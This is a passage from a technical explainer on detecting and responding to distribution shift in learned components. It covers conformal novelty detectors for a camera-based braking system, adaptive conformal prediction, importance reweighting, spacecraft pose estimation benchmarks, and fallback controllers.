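| Copies per frame | Basic score: median | Basic score: longest | Weighted score: median | Weighted score: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 ms | 12.2 ms | 16.3 ms | 26.3 ms |
| 10 | 21.0 ms | 21.8 ms | 26.7 ms | 34.3 ms |
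| 20 | 42.8 ms | 49.1 ms | 48.0 ms | 54.8 ms |

They concluded that the detector is fast enough for real-time use. This is true with ten copies, but with 20 copies and relevance weighting, the longest time exceeds the limit. The longest time matters more than the median because a late result delays the alarm. Using 20 copies also did not clearly improve the alarm counts, so ten seems the better choice.

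On another computer, Cai and Koutsoukos's version without relevance weighting took about 65 ms with 20 copies. They also tested deep SVDD (support vector data description), which trains a network to map all normal images close to one central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. Deep SVDD took about 2.3 ms per frame, and its average delay was 12 to 18 frames in most settings. A simple search for the ten most similar training images took about two seconds.

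### Ten copies of one frame

The martingale is a fair game only if the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. Cai and colleagues argued in 2021 that this holds in normal conditions because the ten copies are i.i.d. samples from the latent distribution. But the copies all depend on the same frame, so they are independent only once that frame is fixed. The calibration scores, by contrast, come from thousands of different frames.

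Measuring people's heights shows the problem. Suppose 1% of the men in a population are taller than 1.95 m. If we pick one man at random and he is that tall, ten measurements of his height will all have p-values of about 0.01 or less. But they are evidence about only one man, and we had a 1% chance of picking someone that tall.

If the ten copies of a frame are nearly identical, all ten p-values will be 0.01 or less in about 1% of normal frames. If the p-values were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1/M chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by M. Ten p-values of 0.01 correspond to a multiple of about 180 million, so a true martingale would reach it in at most one normal frame in 180 million, but with nearly identical copies this could happen in one normal frame in 100.

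The allowance of 4 only partly compensates. S rises whenever all ten p-values are below about 0.09. If the copies were identical, this would happen on 9% of normal frames. These frames would also tend to cluster, because neighbouring frames look alike, and a cluster of three or four can trigger an alarm.

By 2022 the researchers had changed their position. Cai and Koutsoukos wrote that the p-values from one frame "are not independent and uniformly distributed" but would still be large for familiar images. In the other 2022 paper, Cai and colleagues claimed only that most of the p-values should be well above zero. This weaker claim is reasonable, but it gives no theoretical limit on false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured on normal runs that were not used to choose the threshold.

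Using successive frames instead of copies would not restore the guarantee, because neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. The deep SVDD detector uses successive frames, in a sliding window of ten or more. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window's length by finding when the correlation between scores fell below 0.1, which took about ten frames, so only the frames at opposite ends of the window are nearly independent.

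Even independent images would have slightly dependent p-values, because they share one calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, every new image will look stranger than it should. Bates and colleagues proved that any two such p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). With 3,980 calibration images this is only 0.00025, but the effect grows as more p-values are combined. When there are three times as many new images as calibration images, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. A camera that takes 20 images per second would take that many new images in ten minutes. The braking detector's cumulative sum drops back to zero in normal driving, so it does not accumulate evidence for that long.

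*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the dependence disappears if each new image is added to the calibration set before the next one arrives. This still requires the images to be exchangeable, and those from a car approaching an obstacle are not. Adding each image would also let a slow shift enter the calibration set and come to look normal.

### Does the output add anything?

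In 2021, Cai and colleagues reported that a detector using the component's output showed no significant improvement over methods that use only the input. They had expected it to recognise shifts that an input-only detector would miss.

In a 2022 test on handwritten digits, conditioning an autoencoder on the predicted class improved detection. Cai and colleagues trained a classifier on six of the ten digits and treated the other four as unfamiliar. They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The conditioned autoencoder scored 0.878, compared with 0.723 for an ordinary one. When the shift consisted of coloured digits or photographs of house numbers, both scored 1.000.

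The digit result is consistent with the earlier one. During training, conditioning gave the autoencoder information about which images belong to the same class. This improved its model of familiar images. In operation, it still calculated its score from the image alone.

Detection was less successful on the gearbox data, the example of label concept shift. Under the higher load, the damage classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%, but the AUROC based on reconstruction was only 0.58. A component can therefore lose much of its accuracy while the detector barely distinguishes its inputs from normal ones. Scoring each example by the distance between its latent variables and the centre of its predicted class raised the AUROC to 0.70. A regression component cannot use this score because its continuous output has no classes, and therefore no class centres.

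### Why pure concept shift is invisible

In a pure concept shift, the relation between image and distance changes but the images do not, so no detector can recognise the shift from the images alone.

Let A(x₁, …, xₜ) be the probability that the detector has raised an alarm by frame t, given the images up to that point. It is a probability and not simply yes or no because the detector may use random numbers, as when it samples copies. The overall chance of an alarm is

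P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₜ) · A(x₁, …, xₜ), summed over all image sequences

This formula does not include the true distances. If the shift leaves the probability of every image sequence unchanged, the sum also stays the same. The chance of an alarm after the shift therefore equals the chance of a false alarm before it. A detector that raises false alarms in 2% of normal runs will raise an alarm in 2% of shifted runs, and one with no false alarms will never detect the shift.

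Giving the detector the component's prediction as well as the image does not help. The component computes its prediction f(x) from the image x with fixed weights, so any rule that uses both x and f(x) depends only on x. The same applies to relevance maps, prediction intervals and disagreement between networks that receive the same image.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument and checks it on data from two domains. A pure concept shift left every monitoring measure exactly the same. This was inevitable because the same inputs always give the same results, so the experiment confirms that the software works as intended but does not confirm the theorem.

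The literature on concept drift, a common name for shifts that develop over time, makes the same distinction. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a monitor without true outputs can detect only drift that changes the inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that label-free methods assume that the inputs and their relation to the output usually change together. Its method, CDSeer, uses true outputs for some of the data and aims to detect concept drift even when the inputs stay the same.

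A monitor can detect a large shift from a few true outputs. In the front-bumper example, where every estimate is 2 m too long, one measurement of the gap after a stop would reveal the shift, because the network's usual error is only 0.06 m. A small shift takes more measurements to distinguish from ordinary variation in the error.

Adding another sensor's readings to x can also make a shift visible. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary double-size vehicle, and apparent size is the network's only cue. The car moves 1 m between images, but the estimated distance falls by only 0.5 m. Comparing that fall with the distance travelled, measured from wheel rotation, would expose the error. However, a normal-size vehicle at half the distance, moving away at 10 m/s, would produce the same readings. The check would also miss the 2 m error from the bumper example, because a constant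 error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the next.

Feedback also breaks the theorem's assumption. If the distance estimates are 2 m too long, the car brakes too late and stops too close to the obstacle, which changes the sequence of images. Each image still resembles the training data, which cover distances down to 0 m, so a detector that checks frames individually would not raise an alarm. A monitor that compares whole runs could detect that they now end closer to the obstacle, but the car may already have touched it by then.

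The braking detector can also miss changes in how often familiar distances occur, because its martingale grows only when there are many small p-values. Such a shift changes P(x), so a test on a large collection of images could find it.

### Detectors that use several frames together

Some faults are visible only in the sequence of frames. If a camera freezes and repeats one normal image, every frame has an ordinary p-value even though the car is getting no new images of the road. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tested this case in the CARLA simulator and found that two detectors that score frames one at a time, including Cai and Koutsoukos's original autoencoder, performed poorly.

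CODiT scores windows of 16 frames, which would be 0.8 seconds of images in the braking system. It works as follows:

1. During training, a program alters each window at random. It may double the speed, shuffle the frames, reverse them all, reverse only the second half, or leave them as they are.
2. A network learns to identify which change the program made.
3. In operation, the detector applies a random change to the latest window and measures how badly the network identifies it. This error is the nonconformity score.
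4. It repeats step 3 a total of 20 times, calculates a p-value each time and combines the 20 values with Fisher's method.

In a frozen recording, all 16 frames are the same, so shuffling or reversing them changes nothing and the network cannot identify what the program did to them. In the tests, CODiT detected frozen cameras better than an earlier detector based on the motion between frames.

It also did well on weather, which is visible in single frames. Kaur and colleagues trained the detectors on clear daytime drives and used image-editing software to add fog, snow or darkness to other drives. The table gives the AUROC on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

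| Condition | Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder | CODiT |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0 | 99.7 |
| Snow | 53.2 | 96.7 |
| Night | 50.9 | 98.9 |

The autoencoder's results are surprisingly poor, given that it missed none of 92 rainy runs in its developers' own tests. Differences between the two sets of tests may explain this. Cai and Koutsoukos repeated one kind of approach to a stopped car, so their normal images were much alike, whereas Kaur and colleagues used drives of varying length. Fog and darkness also remove detail, and an autoencoder may easily reproduce a plain image even if it is unfamiliar. Researchers who test a rival method may also tune it less carefully than its developers would. Still, the results are a strong reason not to assume that a detector that works in rain will also work in fog.

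Kaur and colleagues prove that CODiT's chance of a false alarm on any one window is no higher than a level that the user sets. They take only one calibration window from each recorded drive so that these windows are independent. But their proof also treats the 20 p-values as independent, although all 20 come from the same new window. A normal but unusual window could produce small p-values under most of the changes, just as one odd frame affects all ten copies in the braking detector. In their experiments, which used levels from 5% to 50%, the average false-alarm rate was close to the chosen level. Reliable braking would require a much lower level, where dependence between p-values weakens the guarantee most.

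The guarantee does not extend to a sequence of windows, because each window would need a fresh calibration set. Speed is another constraint. Each p-value takes about 3 ms, so computing 20 of them one after another would take 60 ms.

A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), extends CODiT to runs of any length. It combines the p-values from all the windows in a run using rules such as the Bonferroni method or an average. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of p-values, as Bonferroni does, or doubling their average gives a valid result however strongly the p-values depend on one another. Doubling the average would combine the braking detector's ten p-values of 0.01 into a single p-value of 0.02, a much more realistic measure of the evidence in one frame than odds of 180 million to one.

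*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor for learned robot controllers that avoids the problem of dependent frames by calibrating on whole runs. At each moment, the monitor computes a failure score from everything recorded so far. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the average score of successful runs at the same point plus a margin. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in it is no higher than the chosen level, however much its frames depend on one another.

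This design would suit the braking system, whose weighted score rises as the vehicle ahead fills more of the image, even when nothing is wrong. A threshold that rose with the score could prevent some of the false alarms. Calibration would take more driving because each run counts as only one example. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% per run requires at least 19 normal runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. The guarantee covers only runs that resemble the calibration runs, and it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

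## Choosing a response to each type

An alarm from a novelty detector does not always require a response. A learned component may still be accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and the system around it may tolerate some error. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated pole hinged to a cart. A small neural network pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They varied gravity, the pole's length and its mass, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps at each setting. They also calculated how likely the resulting movements would have been under the training conditions. At many settings this likelihood fell sharply while the cart and pole stayed well inside their limits. On average, the network performed well when the pole's mass changed, but it did worse in strong gravity and with poles in one range of lengths.

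A detector that looks for unusual movements would have raised needless alarms at many of these settings. Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to break a safety rule. In one of their tests, a small simulated car must stay more than 0.3 m from every wall for the next five steps. The margin to this rule is the car's smallest distance from a wall over those steps, minus 0.3 m, so a negative margin means a violation. At each step the monitor does the following:

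1. It predicts the car's next five states (position, speed and heading) from the last five.
2. It calculates the margin along the predicted path.
3. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than C, an allowance for prediction error.
4. Once the car has driven those five steps, it calculates the true margin, records how far the prediction was too high, and adjusts C.

### What an adaptive allowance guarantees

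A fixed calibration set cannot supply a reliable value of C after a shift, because the new errors are not exchangeable with the old ones. Lin and colleagues instead used adaptive conformal prediction, a method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The user chooses a target miss rate δ, where a miss is an error larger than C. Let eₜ be 1 if step t is a miss and 0 if it is not. The update rule is

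δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

and C is the value that a share 1 − δₜ of the recorded errors do not exceed. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and so raises C. Each success raises δₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If δₜ falls below zero, C becomes infinite and a miss is impossible.

Adding up the updates over T steps, starting from δ₁ = δ, gives

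number of misses = δT + (δ − δₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T

Since δₜ cannot fall below −γ, the share of misses is at most δ + (δ + γ)/(γT), or 0.1 + 21/T with these settings. This bound holds for any sequence of data, however the distribution shifts.

The limit is useful over long periods. After 15 minutes at 20 frames per second, it is 10.1%. For a seven-second stop of 140 frames, it is 25%, or 35 frames, and many of those misses can come in a row. If δₜ is 0.1 when a shift begins, 23 consecutive misses are possible before C becomes infinite. A car at 20 m/s travels 23 m in that time, and waiting to learn each true margin adds to the delay. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the measured rates dropped suddenly when the cars reached difficult places such as sharp corners.

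No method that relies on past data can avoid this weakness. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that a shift cannot be anticipated, and that the interval issued when it occurs can miss with probability close to one. A method that guarantees a running miss rate of at most α at every step must therefore always be able to miss once more without exceeding α. Before step 1/α, a single miss would exceed that rate, so the intervals must almost always be infinitely wide. For a miss rate of 0.1% at 20 frames per second, this period lasts 50 seconds, much longer than an entire approach.

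Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, obtained bounds for shorter stretches of time and dropped three assumptions from their earlier analysis, including that the size of the shift is known. The bounds still apply to a stretch of time rather than to a single frame.

The long-run guarantee also permits useless intervals. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that the guarantee depends only on how often the intervals contain the true value. A method that gave infinite intervals nine times out of ten and an empty one the remaining time would achieve exactly 90% coverage. Engineers therefore also need to check how many alarms are correct.

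### Precision and recall on two simulated cars

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on the small car, which uses 21 laser beams to steer through a hallway, and on a race car that must keep its distance from other vehicles. For the shifted tests, they removed some of the beams, added noise to the beams, or put more vehicles on the track than in training. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor warned about, and precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a violation.

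They also tested a version that saves the cases with large errors, groups similar ones and trains an extra path predictor for each group. In operation, the monitor chooses the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent movements.

| Setting | Measure | Prediction alone | With adaptive allowance | With allowance and extra predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, normal | Recall | 0.40 | 0.90 | not needed |
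| | Precision | 0.93 | 0.56 | not needed |
| Hallway, five beams missing | Recall | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Precision | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Hallway, strongest noise | Recall | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | Recall | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

With five beams missing, the allowance alone was not enough, and the monitor still missed 44% of violations. The extra predictors raised recall to 0.94 but required data from the new conditions and thousands of passes through that data. On the crowded race track, 41% of the full monitor's alarms were false, which would be too many for a system that responds by braking hard.

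In both studies, the monitor had the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. It could therefore check the braking system's control network, but not its perception network. If the camera's distance estimate is 15 m too long, the predicted margin is also 15 m too large, and the monitor has no true distance with which to correct C. It would need a second source of distance measurements, such as radar.

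### Covariate shift: reweighting or broader data

When unfamiliar inputs threaten safety, the remedy depends on the type of shift. In a covariate shift, the training examples still have the correct relation between input and output, but in the wrong proportions. Engineers can multiply each example's loss by P_use(x) / P_train(x), which makes the weighted average loss an unbiased estimate of the loss in use.

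Large weights reduce the effective amount of data. If heavy rain makes up 1% of 15,920 training images but 30% of cases in use, each rainy image gets a weight of 30 and each dry one about 0.7. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it falls to about 1,680, because the 159 rainy images largely determine the result.

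A flexible model may not need the weights. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2022) explains that a model that can represent the whole relation learns it with or without the weights, given enough data. A limited model cannot be accurate everywhere, so the weights are used to improve its fit where accuracy matters. In a simulation where y = x³ plus noise, a cubic model performed about as well without weights as with them.

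Estimating the weights from images is also difficult. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for language models, reports that the estimated ratios can collapse when the inputs have many dimensions. An engineer could instead calculate the ratio for a recorded condition, such as the rain level. This is valid if images at a given rain level are distributed as they were in training.

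Reweighting cannot fill a support gap. The braking network's training data contains no heavy rain, so the network needs either new images of heavy rain or training that makes it less sensitive to how an image looks.

### From synthetic spacecraft to laboratory images

Broader training has greatly reduced the error in one well-documented regression task, estimating a satellite's orientation and position from a single greyscale image. A spacecraft needs these estimates to approach a satellite that is broken or has no docking aids. Real training images are scarce, so developers train on computer-generated ones. The SPEED+ dataset, from Stanford University and the European Space Agency, contains about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a model of Tango in a laboratory. The photographs are divided into a "lightbox" set, with soft light like that reflected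 from Earth, and a "sunlamp" set, with harsh direct light. The lighting changes the image but not the orientation it shows, so the change from synthetic images to photographs is a covariate shift, and the synthetic images leave a support gap.

The table gives the average rotation error in degrees.

| Network | Laboratory images used in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2022 | None | 44.5 | 81.0 |
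| Best competition entry on each set, 2022 | Some | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| SPNv2 | None | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| SPNv2, refined during use | Without true orientations | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| EagerNet, 2023 | None | 1.75 | 2.66 |
| DINOv3-based network, September 2026 | None | 1.17 | 1.56 |

The baseline network's errors fell to about 6° and 5° when its developers trained it on laboratory images, so the shift had caused most of the error. In *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, Park and D'Amico (2023) trained SPNv2 only on synthetic images but altered them heavily. In a smaller version of the network, adding artificial sun flares reduced the error from 21° to 9° on the lightbox set and from 74° to 27° on the sunlamp set. Randomising the surface textures reduced these errors further, to 6° and 11°. The version in the table had an error of only 0.9° on new synthetic images,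 so a test on those alone would have missed most of its error under laboratory lighting.

Park and D'Amico then let SPNv2 adapt to 4,096 laboratory images without using their true orientations. A regression output has no class probabilities that can be made more confident, but SPNv2 also classifies each pixel as spacecraft or background. The method adjusts a small set of parameters in the shared layers to make those classifications more confident, which improves the features that the orientation estimate uses. The orientation error fell by 2.4° on the lightbox set but only 0.6° on the sunlamp set.

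Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, started from DINOv3, a large network that Meta had already trained on general images. They added small trainable adapters and trained it to locate 11 known points on the satellite, from which a geometric calculation gives the orientation and position. Using a larger network and adding the adapters both reduced the errors. With a single pass per image, the errors were 1.90° and 2.26° for a version with 303 million parameters, and 1.34° and 1.84° for one with 840 million. When they trained only the smaller version's output layers, leaving its original layers unchanged, the errors were 15° and 24°.

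The errors reported in the 2026 result don't include mistakes in locating the satellite, because Church and Nikolian used its true position to crop each image, as the developers of an earlier network had done. They also used the test images to choose some settings. When they chose these settings on half of the images and tested a single model on the other half, the errors were similar, at 1.22° and 1.52°. A few errors were also far larger than the average. The best version was wrong by more than 30° in 0.10% of lightbox images and 0.21% of sunlamp images, about a dozen images in total.

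The most accurate version needs 12 passes per image, and each pass takes 134 ms on a small computer of a kind that has flown in space. This may be fast enough for a slow approach in orbit, but the braking system has only 50 ms per image.

### Target shift: recovering how common each output has become

In a target shift, the correct weight for a training example is w(y) = P_use(y) / P_train(y). Engineers usually have no true outputs from the new setting, so they have to infer the weights from unlabelled inputs, which is much easier when the output is a class than when it is a number.

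Take the earlier example of spray on the lens, where obstacles are at 20 m or 40 m, equally often in training, and 90% of them look as far away as they are. Suppose 74% of obstacles look near after deployment. The weights then satisfy two equations:

0.74 = 0.45 · w(20) + 0.05 · w(40)

0.26 = 0.05 · w(20) + 0.45 · w(40)

The solution is w(20) = 1.6 and w(40) = 0.4, so 80% of obstacles are now at 20 m. In this example, small errors in the observed shares cause only small errors in the result. If the true share of obstacles that looked near were 75%, the estimated share at 20 m would change by 1.25 percentage points. With k classes, there are k equations for k unknown weights.

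When the output is continuous, the sum over classes becomes an integral over every possible distance:

P_use(x) / P_train(x) = ∫ w(y) · P_train(y|x) dy

*ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this equation is ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error on the left-hand side can cause a huge error in w(y). The integral averages w(y) over all the distances an image might show, which smooths out narrow peaks and dips. Recovering them means reversing the smoothing, which magnifies any error on the left-hand side.

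Suppose an image leaves the distance uncertain by a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 m, and w(y) contains a sinusoidal ripple with a wavelength of L metres. Averaging over the error multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−2π²/L²), so recovering the ripple multiplies errors by exp(2π²/L²).

| Length of ripple | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.2 |
| 5 m | 2.2 |
| 2 m | 139 |
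| 1 m | about 370 million |

Kim and colleagues deal with this by penalizing large departures from equal weights. The penalty suppresses ripples that the data cannot determine, but it may also flatten a real peak, such as a cluster of cars stopped at one distance. The calculation reduces to a system of linear equations, one for each training example. Dividing the distances into bands is a cruder solution that brings back a small set of equations, but only if the mix of distances inside each band has not changed.

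Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, proved the first explicit error rates for estimating continuous weights from a finite sample. With n examples, the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−ι/(2ι + 2))

where ι is larger when the true weight function is smoother relative to what the inputs reveal. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. If ι is 1, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For a fixed number of classes, four times as much is normally enough. Liu and Guo also found that a regression model trained with the estimated weights can learn as fast as if there had been no shift, but only with enough data for the weights. Otherwise, errors in the weights dominate.

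Wrong weights are a more serious problem in a target shift than in a covariate shift. In a 2026 version of the paper, Gogolashvili proved that they make a model converge to the wrong relation, and that neither more data nor a more flexible model removes this bias. In a simulated target shift, leaving out the weights increased the error even for the cubic model. When images are blurred, for example, the braking network's estimates are biased toward distances that were common in training, and adding a million images with the same mix of distances would not correct this.

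A component that outputs a probability for each possible distance can correct this without retraining. It multiplies each probability by w(y) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the spray example, this raises the probability of 20 m from 0.10 to the correct 0.31 for an obstacle that looks far. A plain regression network outputs only one number, so it has no probabilities to reweight and engineers have to retrain it.

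Reweighting is often unnecessary for clear images, where a change in traffic hardly affects the best estimate. It matters most in spray or fog, but the weights are hardest to estimate from those images and easiest to estimate from clear ones, which have little smoothing to reverse.

### A changed relation: new true outputs

Data collected before the relation between inputs and outputs changed cannot show the new relation. In the front-bumper example, every old training distance is 2 m too long, and so is any weighted average of them. Engineers need true outputs from the new setting, but sometimes only a few. A constant offset is one unknown number, so engineers could estimate it closely from a few measured stops. Unfamiliar vehicle shapes would require many more examples.

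An exception is a change in how often an unrecorded variable takes each value. If double-size vehicles have risen from 2% to 30% of traffic, the old images contain about 320 useful examples. An engineer can label vehicle size in the old images and give those examples a weight of 15. The network then learns the new average relation, but it still cannot tell the two sizes apart if they produce identical images.

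DAgger obtains correct outputs from an expert, who is rarely present when a deployed system fails. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a group of networks that correct one another. During training, a random mask hides some of the sensor readings from each network. In operation, the controller combines the networks' proposed actions, giving more influence to the more confident networks. After every step, each network adjusts its weights to bring its own output closer to the combined action.

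Lemmel and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. A constant error in one joint reading stopped it from walking. Over 100 episodes of adjustment, groups that received 50% or 70% of the readings recovered almost their original performance, while a group that received every reading did not recover. When a sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a physical robot or with several sensors failing in different ways at once.

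The method works because some networks do not use the faulty sensor. The braking system, however, has only one camera. A double-size vehicle would mislead every network that judges distance by apparent size, and their agreement would reinforce the error.

### Responding while the system is moving

Collecting data and retraining take days or months, but a moving car needs a response within a fraction of a second. The simplest response is to abstain, meaning that the component gives no output when the detector raises an alarm. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, object that this leaves a system without a decision when no human can take over. Even when someone can, frequent alarms are harmful because people begin to ignore them, as has happened with medical monitors. Without a distance estimate, the braking system must still determine how hard to brake, while the car travels another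 metre with every frame.

A fallback controller lets engineers choose a response in advance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unverified controller normally operates the system and a simple controller that engineers can verify serves as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority without requiring engineers to verify that controller.

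The switch to the fallback has to happen while the fallback can still work. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when heavy rain begins, the detector takes 0.15 seconds to raise an alarm, and the fallback then brakes at 7 m/s². If the obstacle was 35 m away when the rain began, the car stops about 3 m short of it. If it was 30 m away, the car hits it at about 17 km/h. With a delay of one second, as in the tests where rain increased gradually, the obstacle would have to be at least 49 m away for the car to stop in time.

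The main drawback of a fallback is lost performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that formal proofs of safety tend to be conservative and limit what a system can do. It also considers filters that overwrite unsafe commands and controllers that blend two sets of commands. A false alarm in the braking system could cause an emergency stop in front of other traffic. An aircraft in flight may not be able to stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying safely. Any fallback also needs reliable inputs. Even a verified brake controller will brake at the wrong time if it receives the same faulty camera estimate.

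Another option is to transform the input so that the existing network can use it. Lin and Lee describe SuperStAR, which uses a learned policy to apply a sequence of operations, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, that bring images closer to the training distribution. The network's weights stay unchanged, so the system can keep operating. SuperStAR partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers after changes in weather and image quality.

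Distance estimation requires more care, because an operation that preserves a class label can still change the distance estimate. For example, enlarging an image of a car by 10% makes the car look about 9% closer. Transformation also cannot restore an obstacle that rain has hidden completely. It could even make matters worse by producing an image that looks normal to the detector while the estimate is still wrong. Nor can it correct a changed relation between image and distance, since the images of a double-size vehicle may already look normal.

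Adapting the network has the widest potential, but the network may perform badly while it learns, and the developers' earlier tests no longer apply to its new weights. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) found that even near-perfect detection did not lead to useful adaptation. Zhao trained a controller to make a simulated figure walk, then made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. A detector separated normal from shifted conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But fine-tuning the controller lowered its score in normal conditions by 20 points in one set of runs and 50 in another, and adding a single correction network for all conditions lowered it by 410.

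Zhao's alternative leaves the original controller unchanged and adds a separate correction for each known kind of shift. Each correction acts only when the detector recognises that shift. With the heavier torso, this raised the score by 5 to 8 points, and the score in normal conditions did not change significantly. The gain is statistically clear but very small in practice. The controller scored only about 26 with the heavier torso, compared with more than 930 under milder changes in friction or damping, so the figure still could not walk properly.

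The same approach did not help when Zhao weakened the motors. The score fell by 17 points, though this could have been chance. Scores with weak motors varied so much between runs that it was hard to tell from them which actions were better. Zhao also tried eight ways of distinguishing familiar kinds of shift from new ones, but their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, close to guessing. A person therefore still had to define in advance which shifts the system should recognise and which correction each should trigger.
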